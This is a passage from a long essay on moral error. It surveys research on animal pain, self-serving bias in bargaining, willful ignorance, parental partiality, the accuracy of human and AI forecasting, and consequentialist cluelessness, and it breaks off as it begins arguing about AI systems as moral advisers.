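Lynne Sneddon and colleagues (2003) injected acid or bee venom into the lips of rainbow trout. The trout rocked from side to side, and those given acid rubbed their lips on the gravel. Trout given acid or venom took about three hours to start eating again, compared with 80 minutes for the other fish, and morphine reduced the unusual behaviour. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022) let bumblebees choose between feeders heated to 55°C and cooler ones. The bees avoided the heat when the cool feeders offered equally sweet food, but accepted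 it more often when the cool feeders' food was less sweet, a trade-off that a simple reflex would not produce. Eleftherios Kasiouras and colleagues (2024) recorded activity in the central nervous systems of shore crabs when they put acid on the crabs' soft tissues, which shows that the signal travels beyond the injured spot.

None of this proves that the animals feel anything, since a robot could also be built to protect an injury and to accept some damage in order to get fuel. Ben Diggles and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of the research on fish and aquatic invertebrates is hard to replicate or has simpler explanations. That year, dozens of scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which says there is at least a "realistic possibility" that all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, have conscious experiences. The sceptics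 have not shown this cautious claim to be wrong.

Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimate that people catch between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Wladimir Alonso and colleagues (2025) estimate that a trout suffocating in air endures about 10 minutes of moderate to intense pain, with a range of 2 to 22 minutes. Their estimate assumes that trout can feel pain.

A person can act on such figures without being certain that fish feel pain. Suppose that stunning a trout before slaughter costs 1 penny and would spare it ten minutes of pain if it can feel any. Someone who would pay 5 pence to prevent that much pain in a fish that certainly felt it should pay for the stunning if they think the chance that trout feel pain is above 20 per cent. For someone who would pay 50 pence, the threshold is 2 per cent. Evidence that raised the probability from 10 to 30 per cent would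 change the first person's decision but not the second's, because the second would already pay at 10 per cent. Someone who thinks that a fish's pain doesn't matter will refuse to pay even if they are certain that trout feel it.

### Predicting preferences by machine

If relatives are right only about two-thirds of the time, an algorithm called a patient preference predictor might do better. It estimates what an incapacitated patient would choose, usually from what similar people have said they want. In 2007, Shalowitz and his co-authors tested a very simple version based on the preferences of the general population and found it about as accurate as relatives. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and past medical decisions, so that it would predict that person's choices and not just those of people of the same age and sex.

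The best-known test of this idea outside medicine is by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model predict each person's answers to a long social survey. The model got 69 per cent of the answers right. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81 per cent of their own answers, so the model was about 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. A model given only a person's age, sex, race and politics reached about 71 per cent on this relative measure, so the interviews improved the predictions, but these basic facts accounted for much of the accuracy.

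A larger set of tests was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of Americans from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the twins' answers with the real people's in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, no better than models given only basic demographic facts, and the correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was about 0.2. As with the stroke drug, a predictor can score well by giving the most common answers while missing how individuals differ. For a patient with unusual wishes, those differences matter most, though newer models may predict them better.

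*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a tool that predicts what the patient would choose. The other five said they wouldn't use one, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. Making the predictions more accurate wouldn't make the tool more useful to them. Many also thought that the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made, and some worried that hospitals would use predictions to refuse expensive care.

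Predicting people's preferences correctly doesn't determine whose preferences should count. Bursztyn and colleagues measured what Saudi husbands think because husbands usually make the final decision about whether their wives work. A system could predict every husband's opinion perfectly without giving any reason to think that husbands should make that decision.

It also leaves open which of a person's own preferences should count if they change. Suppose a woman has always said she would rather die than live paralysed, and an accident leaves her paralysed and unconscious. Her husband learns from a predictor that she would refuse the ventilator if she could answer today, but that if the doctors keep her alive, within two years she will be glad they did. Even though both predictions are correct, he still has to decide whether to follow the wish she has now or the one she would come to have.

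## Experiments on self-interest and partiality

The husband may also have his own interests. He has a reason to follow the wish his wife has now if he dreads years of nursing her, and a reason to prefer the wish she would come to have if he can't bear to lose her. Self-interest can affect both which facts people look for and which principles they apply. Historians can only infer how far slaveholders' profits shaped their beliefs, but experimenters can randomly assign people a stake and see how their judgments change.

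### One case file, two fair prices

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, ran such an experiment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages about an injured motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision in Texas. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the driver paid what a real judge had awarded after reading the same file. The award was $30,560, but the participants did not know this. Each $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar.

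Before bargaining, participants wrote down what a neutral third party would think fair and guessed the judge's award. They earned an extra dollar if their guess was within $5,000 of the award (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). In an earlier study using the same case, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $14,500 higher than the drivers', and their "fair" figures were about $17,700 higher. Engel and Glöckner (2012) point out in *Role-Induced Bias in Court* that roles biased the judgments of fairness more than the predictions.

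Pairs who disagreed more about the award also settled less often, but this doesn't show that bias prevented settlement, because stubborn people might both make extreme guesses and refuse to compromise. So in 1995 the researchers varied when people learned their role. Half the pairs learned it before reading the file. The others learned it just before bargaining, after they had read the file and written down both figures.

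Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, the two sides' guesses differed by about $18,600 on average, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles only after reading the evidence and guessing, the difference was about $6,900, and 6 per cent failed to settle. That smaller difference must have been due to chance, because nobody had a side when they guessed. Having a stake while reading the evidence therefore seems to push the two sides' guesses apart and make settlement less likely.

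Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the comparison in a computer laboratory. Learning one's role early again reduced settlements, but by much less than in the original study, and their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect over the original result. They still called the replication successful, which seems generous. The original figures probably exaggerate how much it matters when people learn their role.

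*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) describes a similar bias outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked each side which other districts were comparable. A union can honestly report what teachers earn in a nearby district and still mislead itself by leaving out districts that pay less. As Autor notes, though, negotiators might also choose their answers strategically, and this was not an experiment.

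### When the stake has gone

Telling people about the bias did not help. They expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune themselves. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had more success when they asked business students to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676, compared with $21,783 without the exercise, and 1 pair out of 23 (4 per cent) failed to settle, compared with 9 out of 26 (35 per cent). With so few pairs, the true effect could be a good deal smaller. Some students may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Still, the students received no new evidence; they had already read about the weaknesses but had not given them enough weight.

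Self-interest may not be the whole explanation. Engel and Glöckner randomly assigned 149 students to prepare an argument for the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. Afterwards, the students no longer represented either side, and they earned €5 if they correctly predicted how real judges had decided. Those who had argued for the prosecution were still 14 percentage points more likely to predict a conviction. Engel and Glöckner think that people build a coherent story from the evidence, play down whatever conflicts with it, and still believe it when they no longer have to argue for it. Spamann (2024) therefore prefers the name "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias".

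A bias can persist after the motive that started it is gone. A landlord who spent years arguing against rent control may still believe his own arguments after selling his flats. Stark and Milyavsky note that lawyers and law students are also prone to self-serving judgments of fairness when they represent someone else.

### Choosing not to know

People can also protect their interests by choosing not to learn facts. In a 2007 experiment, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked people to choose between two options, each of which paid both them and a stranger. The payments came in two versions.

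| Version | Option A: chooser / stranger | Option B: chooser / stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | $6 / $1 | $5 / $5 |
| Interests agree | $6 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

When people knew that their interests conflicted with a stranger's, 74 per cent gave up a dollar to choose the even split. Others knew only their own payments and that there was an even chance of a conflict. They could press a button to find out whether there was one, at no cost, but 44 per cent did not. In this second group, only 38 per cent of those whose interests did conflict with the stranger's chose the even split.

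Someone who doesn't press the button can defend choosing A, because the stranger will get $3 on average from either option and A gives the chooser an extra dollar. But not looking is hard to defend, since in half of all cases the chooser would learn that giving up $1 would get the stranger $4 more.

Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined studies of this kind, with more than 6,500 participants in total. When participants could choose whether to learn the consequences, about 40 per cent avoided the information, and people acted generously 15.6 percentage points less often than when the researchers told them. Those who chose to look were also more generous than people who were told without asking, as we would expect if selfish people were less likely to look.

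But some people who leave the button alone aren't looking for an excuse. Zachary Grossman (2014) found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose ignorance, so some of those who stayed ignorant when it was the default may just have clicked past the question. In a study of over 6,000 participants, Christine Exley and Judd Kessler (2023) compared the usual game with versions in which ignorance could not protect people's self-image. They concluded that concern for self-image does lead people to avoid information, but much less than researchers had assumed.

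### Principles that suit the case

Loewenstein's participants disagreed partly about what a court would do. An older study by David Messick and Keith Sentis (1979), which Babcock and colleagues describe, did not involve that question. Participants imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours, and said what the second person should get. On average, they said $35.24 when they imagined having worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when they imagined the other person had.

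The second person would get $35.71 at the same hourly rate, or $25 for the same total pay. The ten-hour workers' answer almost matches equal hourly pay, while the seven-hour workers' answer is about halfway between the two principles. Both principles are reasonable, and everyone knew the hours and the pay. Self-interest apparently made one principle look better than the other, and learning more about the work would not have exposed the mistake.

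Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro, David Tannenbaum and Peter Ditto (2009) tested whether people's sympathies affect their moral judgments. They asked Americans whether it was right to kill one man to save a hundred people. In one version the man was called Tyrone Payton and the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other he was called Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone, while conservatives treated the two alike. The researchers also asked about military attacks that killed civilians. Conservatives were more accepting when Americans killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqis killed American civilians, while liberals judged the two cases alike.

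A liberal could defend the difference by saying that it is worse to sacrifice a member of a group whose members have often been sacrificed. But most people the researchers asked said that race should not matter. Liberals who read both versions also tended to stick to their first answer, so they seem to have recognised that the same principle applied to both cases. These sympathies are closer to group loyalty, which also distorts factual beliefs, than to personal gain. The researchers also reported a similar pattern after exposing people to patriotic words, but that result deserves less trust because many other effects of such subtle prompts have failed to replicate.

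### The minds of animals people eat

Meat eaters have a motive to believe that animals feel little. Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) found that people attributed less mind to the animals they considered more edible, but this may be because people prefer not to eat clever animals. In a second study, meat eaters read about a sheep or a cow that would either spend its life moving between fields or be taken to the slaughterhouse. They attributed less mind to the animal when it was going to be slaughtered, although its fate gave no information about what it could feel.

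In a third study, people wrote about how meat gets to the table while expecting to eat either meat or fruit afterwards. Those who expected meat lowered their ratings of the animal's mind, and those who lowered them more felt less bad about the meal. Tyler Jacobs and colleagues (2024) repeated the first two studies with a much larger sample and found the same pattern. They did not repeat the third study, the most direct test of whether a person's own appetite changes what they believe.

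Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan (2016) found that facts about animals' minds can also fail to influence people's moral judgments. Participants showed more moral concern for a tapir or an invented species when told it was intelligent than when told it was not, but being told that pigs were intelligent did not increase concern for them. In another study, people predicted that learning how intelligent pigs are would increase their concern for pigs, but those who did learn this were not more concerned. If someone accepts the facts about pigs and then decides that intelligence matters less than they had thought, any error has moved from a factual premise to an evaluative one.

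### What ethicists believe and do

People can also reach a verdict that goes against their interests and then not act on it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed American professors and found that 60 per cent of ethicists, 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other fields rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the rest, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Ethicists were also no better at answering emails from students. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that university libraries were missing more of their specialist ethics books than of comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

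Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, ethicists behaved no better on most questions, but they more strongly condemned eating meat and said they ate less of it.

The American results suggest that self-interest doesn't always change a person's verdict. An ethicist who likes bacon has a motive to conclude that eating it is fine, yet many concluded the opposite and kept eating it. Their verdicts may be sound, so counting every wrong act as an error of judgment will overstate how common such errors are. Reminding people of what they believe may not be enough to change what they do. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported in 2008 that people cheated less on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but when 25 laboratories repeated the experiment, they found no such effect.

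### A parent's partiality

The motorcyclists and drivers had to say what a neutral person would think fair, so favouring their own side made their answers mistaken. But a parent who rescues their own child from a fire before a stranger's is not obviously making any mistake. They may know that both children are equally frightened and agree that their lives matter equally.

William Godwin argued in 1793 that one should save an archbishop whose books benefit thousands rather than a chambermaid, even if the chambermaid is one's own mother. He thought that being related to the rescuer adds nothing to a person's worth. Bernard Williams objected to this kind of impartial reasoning about rescues. He argued that a man who saves his wife from drowning because she is his wife and because morality permits saving one's wife in such situations has "one thought too many". On this view, loving someone partly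 means treating their needs as special, and a morality that required every such response to pass an impartial test would leave little room for love.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) reply that natural selection would have made people favour their own children whether or not they had good reason to, so the strength of the feeling is poor evidence that it is justified. But natural selection would also have made people think that their own pain is bad, and hardly anyone treats that as a reason to doubt that it is.

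Many impartial theorists accept some favouritism because it has good results. Parents know their own children best, and children do badly without someone devoted to them. This defence depends on facts about how children fare, and it justifies only as much partiality as benefits children generally. It supports reading bedtime stories to one's own child more strongly than buying that child a school place that a poorer child would otherwise have had. Samuel Scheffler describes a related complaint, that special duties give further advantages to people who already benefit from rich and devoted families.

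One possible test of partiality is whether parents would allow everyone else the same favouritism. A mother who saves her own child can accept that another mother would have saved hers, whereas a father who wants the school to expel other boys for fighting but not his own is denying other parents that favouritism. Passing this test doesn't prove that partiality is justified, since a racist might be happy for every race to favour its own.

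Even if parents may favour their children, it doesn't follow that they may misjudge the facts about them. A father whose son has been in a fight has a reason to stand by him but no evidence that the other boy threw the first punch. Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud have questioned this, arguing that a good friend is slower than a stranger to believe bad things about someone. They are probably right about what friends do. But the father can give his son the benefit of the doubt at home and still let somebody else decide who started the fight.

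Godwin and Williams could agree about every fact of the fire and still disagree about the rescue. Their disagreement looks basic, and self-interest doesn't explain it, since neither had a relative in the building.

### More information for a judge with a stake

Telling people the facts makes some of those who would not have looked act more generously. If everyone who looked in the studies that Vu and colleagues combined would have acted the same way anyway, the whole 15.6-point loss of generosity came from the 40 per cent who didn't look. About two in five of them (15.6 ÷ 40) would then have switched from selfish to generous if told the consequences. The others would have been selfish even with the facts, or were already generous without them.

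More information can also make people more biased, because it gives each side more arguments in its own favour. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had people negotiate to avoid a strike that would cost both sides money. The more their ideas of a fair outcome favoured themselves, the longer the strikes lasted. Giving them background information about the dispute made their ideas of fairness more self-serving, and they remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side.

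The order of events in the accident case suggests that bias could be reduced by letting people judge the evidence before they know which side they will be on. Harvard did something similar when its judges read the essays on menstruation without knowing who had written them. This is much harder to do for moral questions about how people already live. A court can replace a judge who owns shares in the defendant's company, but it is hard to find impartial judges of how intelligent pigs are, because meat-eaters have reasons to want the answer to be low and vegetarians have reasons to want it to be high.

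## How well consequences can be predicted

Even a judge with nothing at stake usually has to decide before knowing what will happen. Suppose a town is considering a night-time curfew for teenagers. The curfew has an even chance of working. If it works, it will prevent crimes and do 100 units of good, and if it doesn't, it will do none. Either way it will do 40 units of harm, mostly in lost freedom.

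Person A favours the curfew if its expected benefit exceeds its harm, which happens when the chance of success is above 40/100, or 0.4. This is A's decision threshold, the probability of an outcome above which a given set of values favours acting. If the chance of success is 0.5, the curfew has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10, so A votes for it. If A knew beforehand whether the curfew would work, A would impose it only when it would, gaining 100 − 40 = 60 half the time, or 30 on average. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 30 − 10 = 20 to A.

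Person B cares more about teenagers' freedom and counts the harm as 90. B's threshold is 0.9, so B votes no. Perfect knowledge would let B gain 10 half the time, or 5 on average. Person C thinks it is wrong to confine people who have done nothing, whatever the results. Because this is a protected value, perfect knowledge is worth nothing to C.

Real forecasts are imperfect. Suppose a good forecaster is equally likely to put the chance of success at 0.8 or 0.2.

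| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts if the chance of success is above | 0.4 | 0.9 | Never |
| Expected value with no forecast | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| With the good forecast | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| With perfect knowledge | 30 | 5 | 0 |

The good forecast helps A, who can avoid a curfew that will probably fail. It does not help B, who would make the same choice either way because 0.8 and 0.2 are both on the same side of B's threshold.

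If all three learn that the curfew will work, A and B support it and C still opposes it. If they learn that it will fail, all three oppose it.

### Experts and superforecasters

The best-known evidence on expert forecasts is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probability of events such as a change of government or a war. On average, their forecasts were little more accurate than rating every outcome equally likely, and less accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than outside it. About 15 per cent of the events that experts had called impossible happened.

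Tetlock found that experts who explained everything with one big idea made worse predictions than those who drew on many. When they were wrong, they often said that the event had nearly happened, or would happen soon, and kept their theory. The planters and abolitionists whose predictions about emancipation failed resembled these experts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system, also concludes from the literature that experts are often poor forecasters in their own area.

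Better methods produce better forecasts. From 2011 an American intelligence research agency ran tournaments in which teams predicted world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered thousands of volunteers and called the best few per cent "superforecasters". Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. That is a large improvement, but laws last much longer than 300 days.

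### Where AI forecasters stand

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms, and a program generates its "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

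In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The difference was modest, since a forecaster who always gave the right answer a 68 per cent probability would score about 0.10, and one who gave it 72 per cent would score about 0.08. An update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026.

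The gap between AI models and superforecasters seems to have closed sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment than dataset questions.

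The institute acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the two sides answered different questions and could be compared only through a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment, a company with an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, raised other objections. Its article *Not So Fast* points out that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered largely from databases. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant who noted that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

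*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), points out that forecasters on market questions receive the current market price, which already summarises what many people think. It found that, of the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than this price and none reliably beat it. A system could therefore do very well on these questions by copying the market. Superforecasters could too, so this doesn't show that humans are better, but it does make a tie less informative about either side's judgment.

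AI systems have also done well in open competition. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. The questions included how much Brent crude would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

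These results suggest that the best AI systems are about as good as the best humans at this kind of question, but not yet that they are better. AI forecasts are also much cheaper than superforecasts, which can cost over $10,000 and take a week. A town council could afford to ask an AI about its curfew, but the answer would be this good only if the AI's skill carries over to questions of that kind.

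### Average effects and individual lives

Experiments offer a closer test, because a control group shows what would have happened without the policy. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave AI models the published plans of economic studies, most of them randomised trials, whose results appeared only after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, predicted 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations.

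That is less impressive than it sounds, because most effects are small. Always guessing the average effect from the other papers gives a median error of 0.082. Astra did improve on that guess, with a mean squared error about 40 per cent lower (0.021 against 0.035). The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. For five of the six models, 75 to 83 per cent of results fell within the 80 per cent prediction range. Vivalt did not compare the models with human forecasters, and notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to predict.

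In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and a working-paper version reports a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. However, they systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A model with this bias could rank ten anti-crime policies in the right order and still lead A to adopt one that isn't worth 40.

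All these predictions concern averages over many people, and individual lives have proved much harder to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict what had happened to American families by the time a child was 15. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine and including data from interviews with parents, teachers and the children. They also had the outcomes at 15 for half the families and had to predict the rest. The six outcomes included school grades, eviction and whether the child's main carer had lost a job.

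The organisers measured accuracy by how much a prediction reduced squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone. The best predictions reduced it by about 20 per cent for grades and material hardship, and by about 5 per cent for the other four outcomes. This means the typical error shrank by about 11 per cent for grades and hardship, and by less than 3 per cent for the rest. A model with just four variables, including the mother's education and the child's earlier grades, did nearly as well as the best entries.

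The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They all tended to miss the families who were evicted, which suggests that the obstacle was not any one team's technique. The competition took place in 2017, so newer systems might do somewhat better, and the organisers had removed genetic and geographic information for privacy. Still, Salganik and colleagues are right to warn courts and child-protection agencies against assuming that they can predict what will happen to a family because they have a detailed file on it. An average is enough for a legislator who wants to know how many evictions a rent subsidy would prevent, but not for a social worker deciding whether to take a particular child from its parents.

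### Questions that nobody has scored

Forecasting contests favour questions that will have a clear answer within months, so that organisers can score the forecasts. Moral choices often depend on questions that are harder to check. For example, someone deciding whether to abolish the death penalty wants to know how many murders there would be over several decades with it and without it, but nobody can observe both outcomes.

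A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), current AI systems have not been tested on such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested earlier systems about a year before the article and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. AI systems have probably improved since, but experts at the institute thought they were still behind the top human forecasters.

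Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the moral question. For example, a forecast that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win the next election could be right even if their policies do no harm, because a bad economy may lead voters to turn to them and then persist. Similarly, towns with curfews may have more crime than towns without them because crime led them to impose the curfews, so A and B need to know what the curfew itself would cause.

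Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to study how well consequences can be predicted. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome changes, which is impossible with a real town. This lets them compare causal forecasts with ordinary ones, though a system that does well may have learned only how the game works.

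Long-term forecasts are harder still to check. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test them over many years. Astral Codex Ten mentions a single study of 25-year forecasts, all made by humans. It also notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. They usually start from how often something has happened in the past, which may work badly when the future is unlike the past.

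### What more data cannot supply

Some predictions fail because nobody has used the available information. One AI system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board to answer a single tournament question, which few human forecasters would have had time to do. In a study published in 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed members of 40 families from the Fragile Families Challenge to find out why its predictions had failed. Data on more families or better survey questions could reduce some of the error. Other errors came from events, such as a death in the family, that no survey could have recorded when the children were nine because they hadn't happened yet.

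In a chaotic system, tiny differences in starting conditions grow until they make forecasts unreliable. Weather forecasts become little better than chance after about 15 days. If errors double every two days, forecasting one week further ahead requires measuring the atmosphere more than ten times as precisely, and forecasting two weeks further ahead requires more than a hundred times the precision. Nobody knows how much of human history is chaotic in this way.

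People also react to forecasts. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge when they expect traffic, so that if an official announces that *x* per cent of them will use it, 80 − 0.6*x* per cent do. If the official announces 80 per cent, only 32 per cent use the bridge, but an announcement of 50 per cent turns out to be correct. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions. It need not exist for a single yes-or-no choice, because someone determined to do the opposite of whatever a forecaster announces will make every announcement wrong.

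Sometimes several forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each would come true if it were announced. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, its customers withdraw their money and it fails. If she announces that it will survive, they leave their money there and it survives. She can't choose between these forecasts by their accuracy, so she has to decide which outcome would be better, and that requires values.

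Finally, some outcomes are never observed. A social worker who places a child in foster care never learns how that child would have done at home. A large trial can estimate average outcomes, but not exactly how many children foster care helps or harms. Suppose 60 per cent of children left at home do well, compared with 70 per cent of those in foster care. Foster care might help 10 per cent of children and harm none, or it might help 40 per cent and harm 30 per cent. Either would produce the same trial results, and a larger trial of the same kind would not show which is true. The difference matters to someone who thinks that harming a child is worse than failing to help one.

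Even if we knew everything that will happen, we would still need to know how the child would have turned out at home. The philosopher Alan Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is always a fact about what would have happened. If the world contains real chance, there may be no definite answer, only a range of probabilities.

### Cluelessness

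In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that consequentialism makes right and wrong almost impossible to know because it judges acts only by their results. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman*, his argument starts from the fact that many acts affect who will be born. Each person who is born affects who is born later, for as long as there are people. People can therefore foresee only a tiny fraction of the actual consequences. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, hardly anyone can tell which acts are right. Since everyone can tell that Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false.

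In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people's journeys, which changes when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child they have. These effects don't fade, because each new person affects others in turn, and we can't expect them to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, their total will typically be about 100 units from zero, which easily outweighs the help to the old lady. Greaves concludes that in roughly half of all cases, taking every effect into account would reverse a judgment based on the immediate effects alone.

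She replies that people should act on the expected value of the consequences, given their evidence. Helping the old lady could lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but so could not helping her, and there is no reason to think either more likely. These possibilities therefore cancel out in expected value, although the actual effects will not. That leaves the old lady's safe crossing as the reason to help her.

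Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, by which people should assign equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than another. Applied generally, the principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book has a single-coloured cover could give "red" a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or one in ten, because red is one of ten colours on a list. Greaves answers that only the unrestricted principle fails. Every story in which helping produces a dictator has an exact counterpart in which not helping does, and it would be absurd to treat one as more likely. She admits that nobody has stated the correct restriction, but her answer is convincing for cases like this.

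A fully informed consequentialist judge, who knew the whole future, would condemn about half of all such small kindnesses. By that standard, about half of the people who stop to help are making an error by their own values. It is more sensible to reserve that criticism for people who overlooked facts they could have known, as Calhoun did with the census.

Greaves thinks that a different kind of cluelessness is a serious problem. Charities that distribute bednets against malaria can estimate how many children's lives they save. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not mirror images, so nobody can simply cancel them. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between the two kinds of case fails, and that the problem is worse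 than she believes.)

A range of probabilities can represent this uncertainty. Suppose the evidence about the curfew supports any figure from 0.2 to 0.7. B can ignore the uncertainty, because the whole range is below 0.9. For A, the curfew's expected value runs from −20 at 0.2 to +30 at 0.7. Under the more liberal of two rules that Greaves considers, A may choose either option, because neither is better at every probability in the range. Under the stricter rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range, so neither option is permissible for A. Better forecasts would help A by narrowing the range until it no longer included 0.4.

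### Verdicts that need fewer forecasts

C could decide about the curfew without any of this, knowing only that it confines people who have done nothing wrong. Similarly, someone who thinks that officials must never frame an innocent man needs to know that he is innocent, but not whether the town will riot. Facts about the past and present, such as whether a person is innocent, made a promise or is telling a lie, are usually easier to check than the remote future.

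Greaves replies that every plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, and in lecture slides she calls the problem "just as bad" for theories other than consequentialism. Her claim is right about duties to help people, since nobody can decide which charity to support without estimating what it will achieve. It seems exaggerated for prohibitions, because a person who refuses to torture a prisoner on the grounds that torture is wrong doesn't have to predict the long-term effects of refusing.

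But prohibitions don't remove the need for forecasts, because most acts carry only a risk of doing what is forbidden. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in 2006. Driving to work might kill a pedestrian, so someone who says that one must never kill an innocent person has to say how large a risk is acceptable. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent. Two separate acts that each carry a 4 per cent risk are then both permissible, but together they carry a 7.8 per cent risk (1 − 0.96²), which is over the limit. A forecaster could tell C these risks exactly, but C would still have to decide where to set the limit and whether it applies to each act or to both together.

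## AI systems as better-informed moral judges and advisers

C might also ask the AI that estimated the risks to choose the limit, in which case it would be judging as well as forecasting. The argument that it would judge better than C has four premises: much moral error comes from false beliefs about facts, AI systems will know those facts better than people do, they will apply sound values to the facts, and people will accept their verdicts.

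The argument needs all four conditions to hold. Suppose false beliefs cause 80 of every 100 mistaken moral judgments, and in each case an AI has an 80 per cent chance each of knowing the relevant fact, weighing it soundly and persuading the person. It would then correct 41 of the 100 (100 × 0.8⁴). The true figure would probably be lower, because people who hold a false belief because they profit from it, as many slaveholders did, are unusually likely to reject a correction.

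### Three designs

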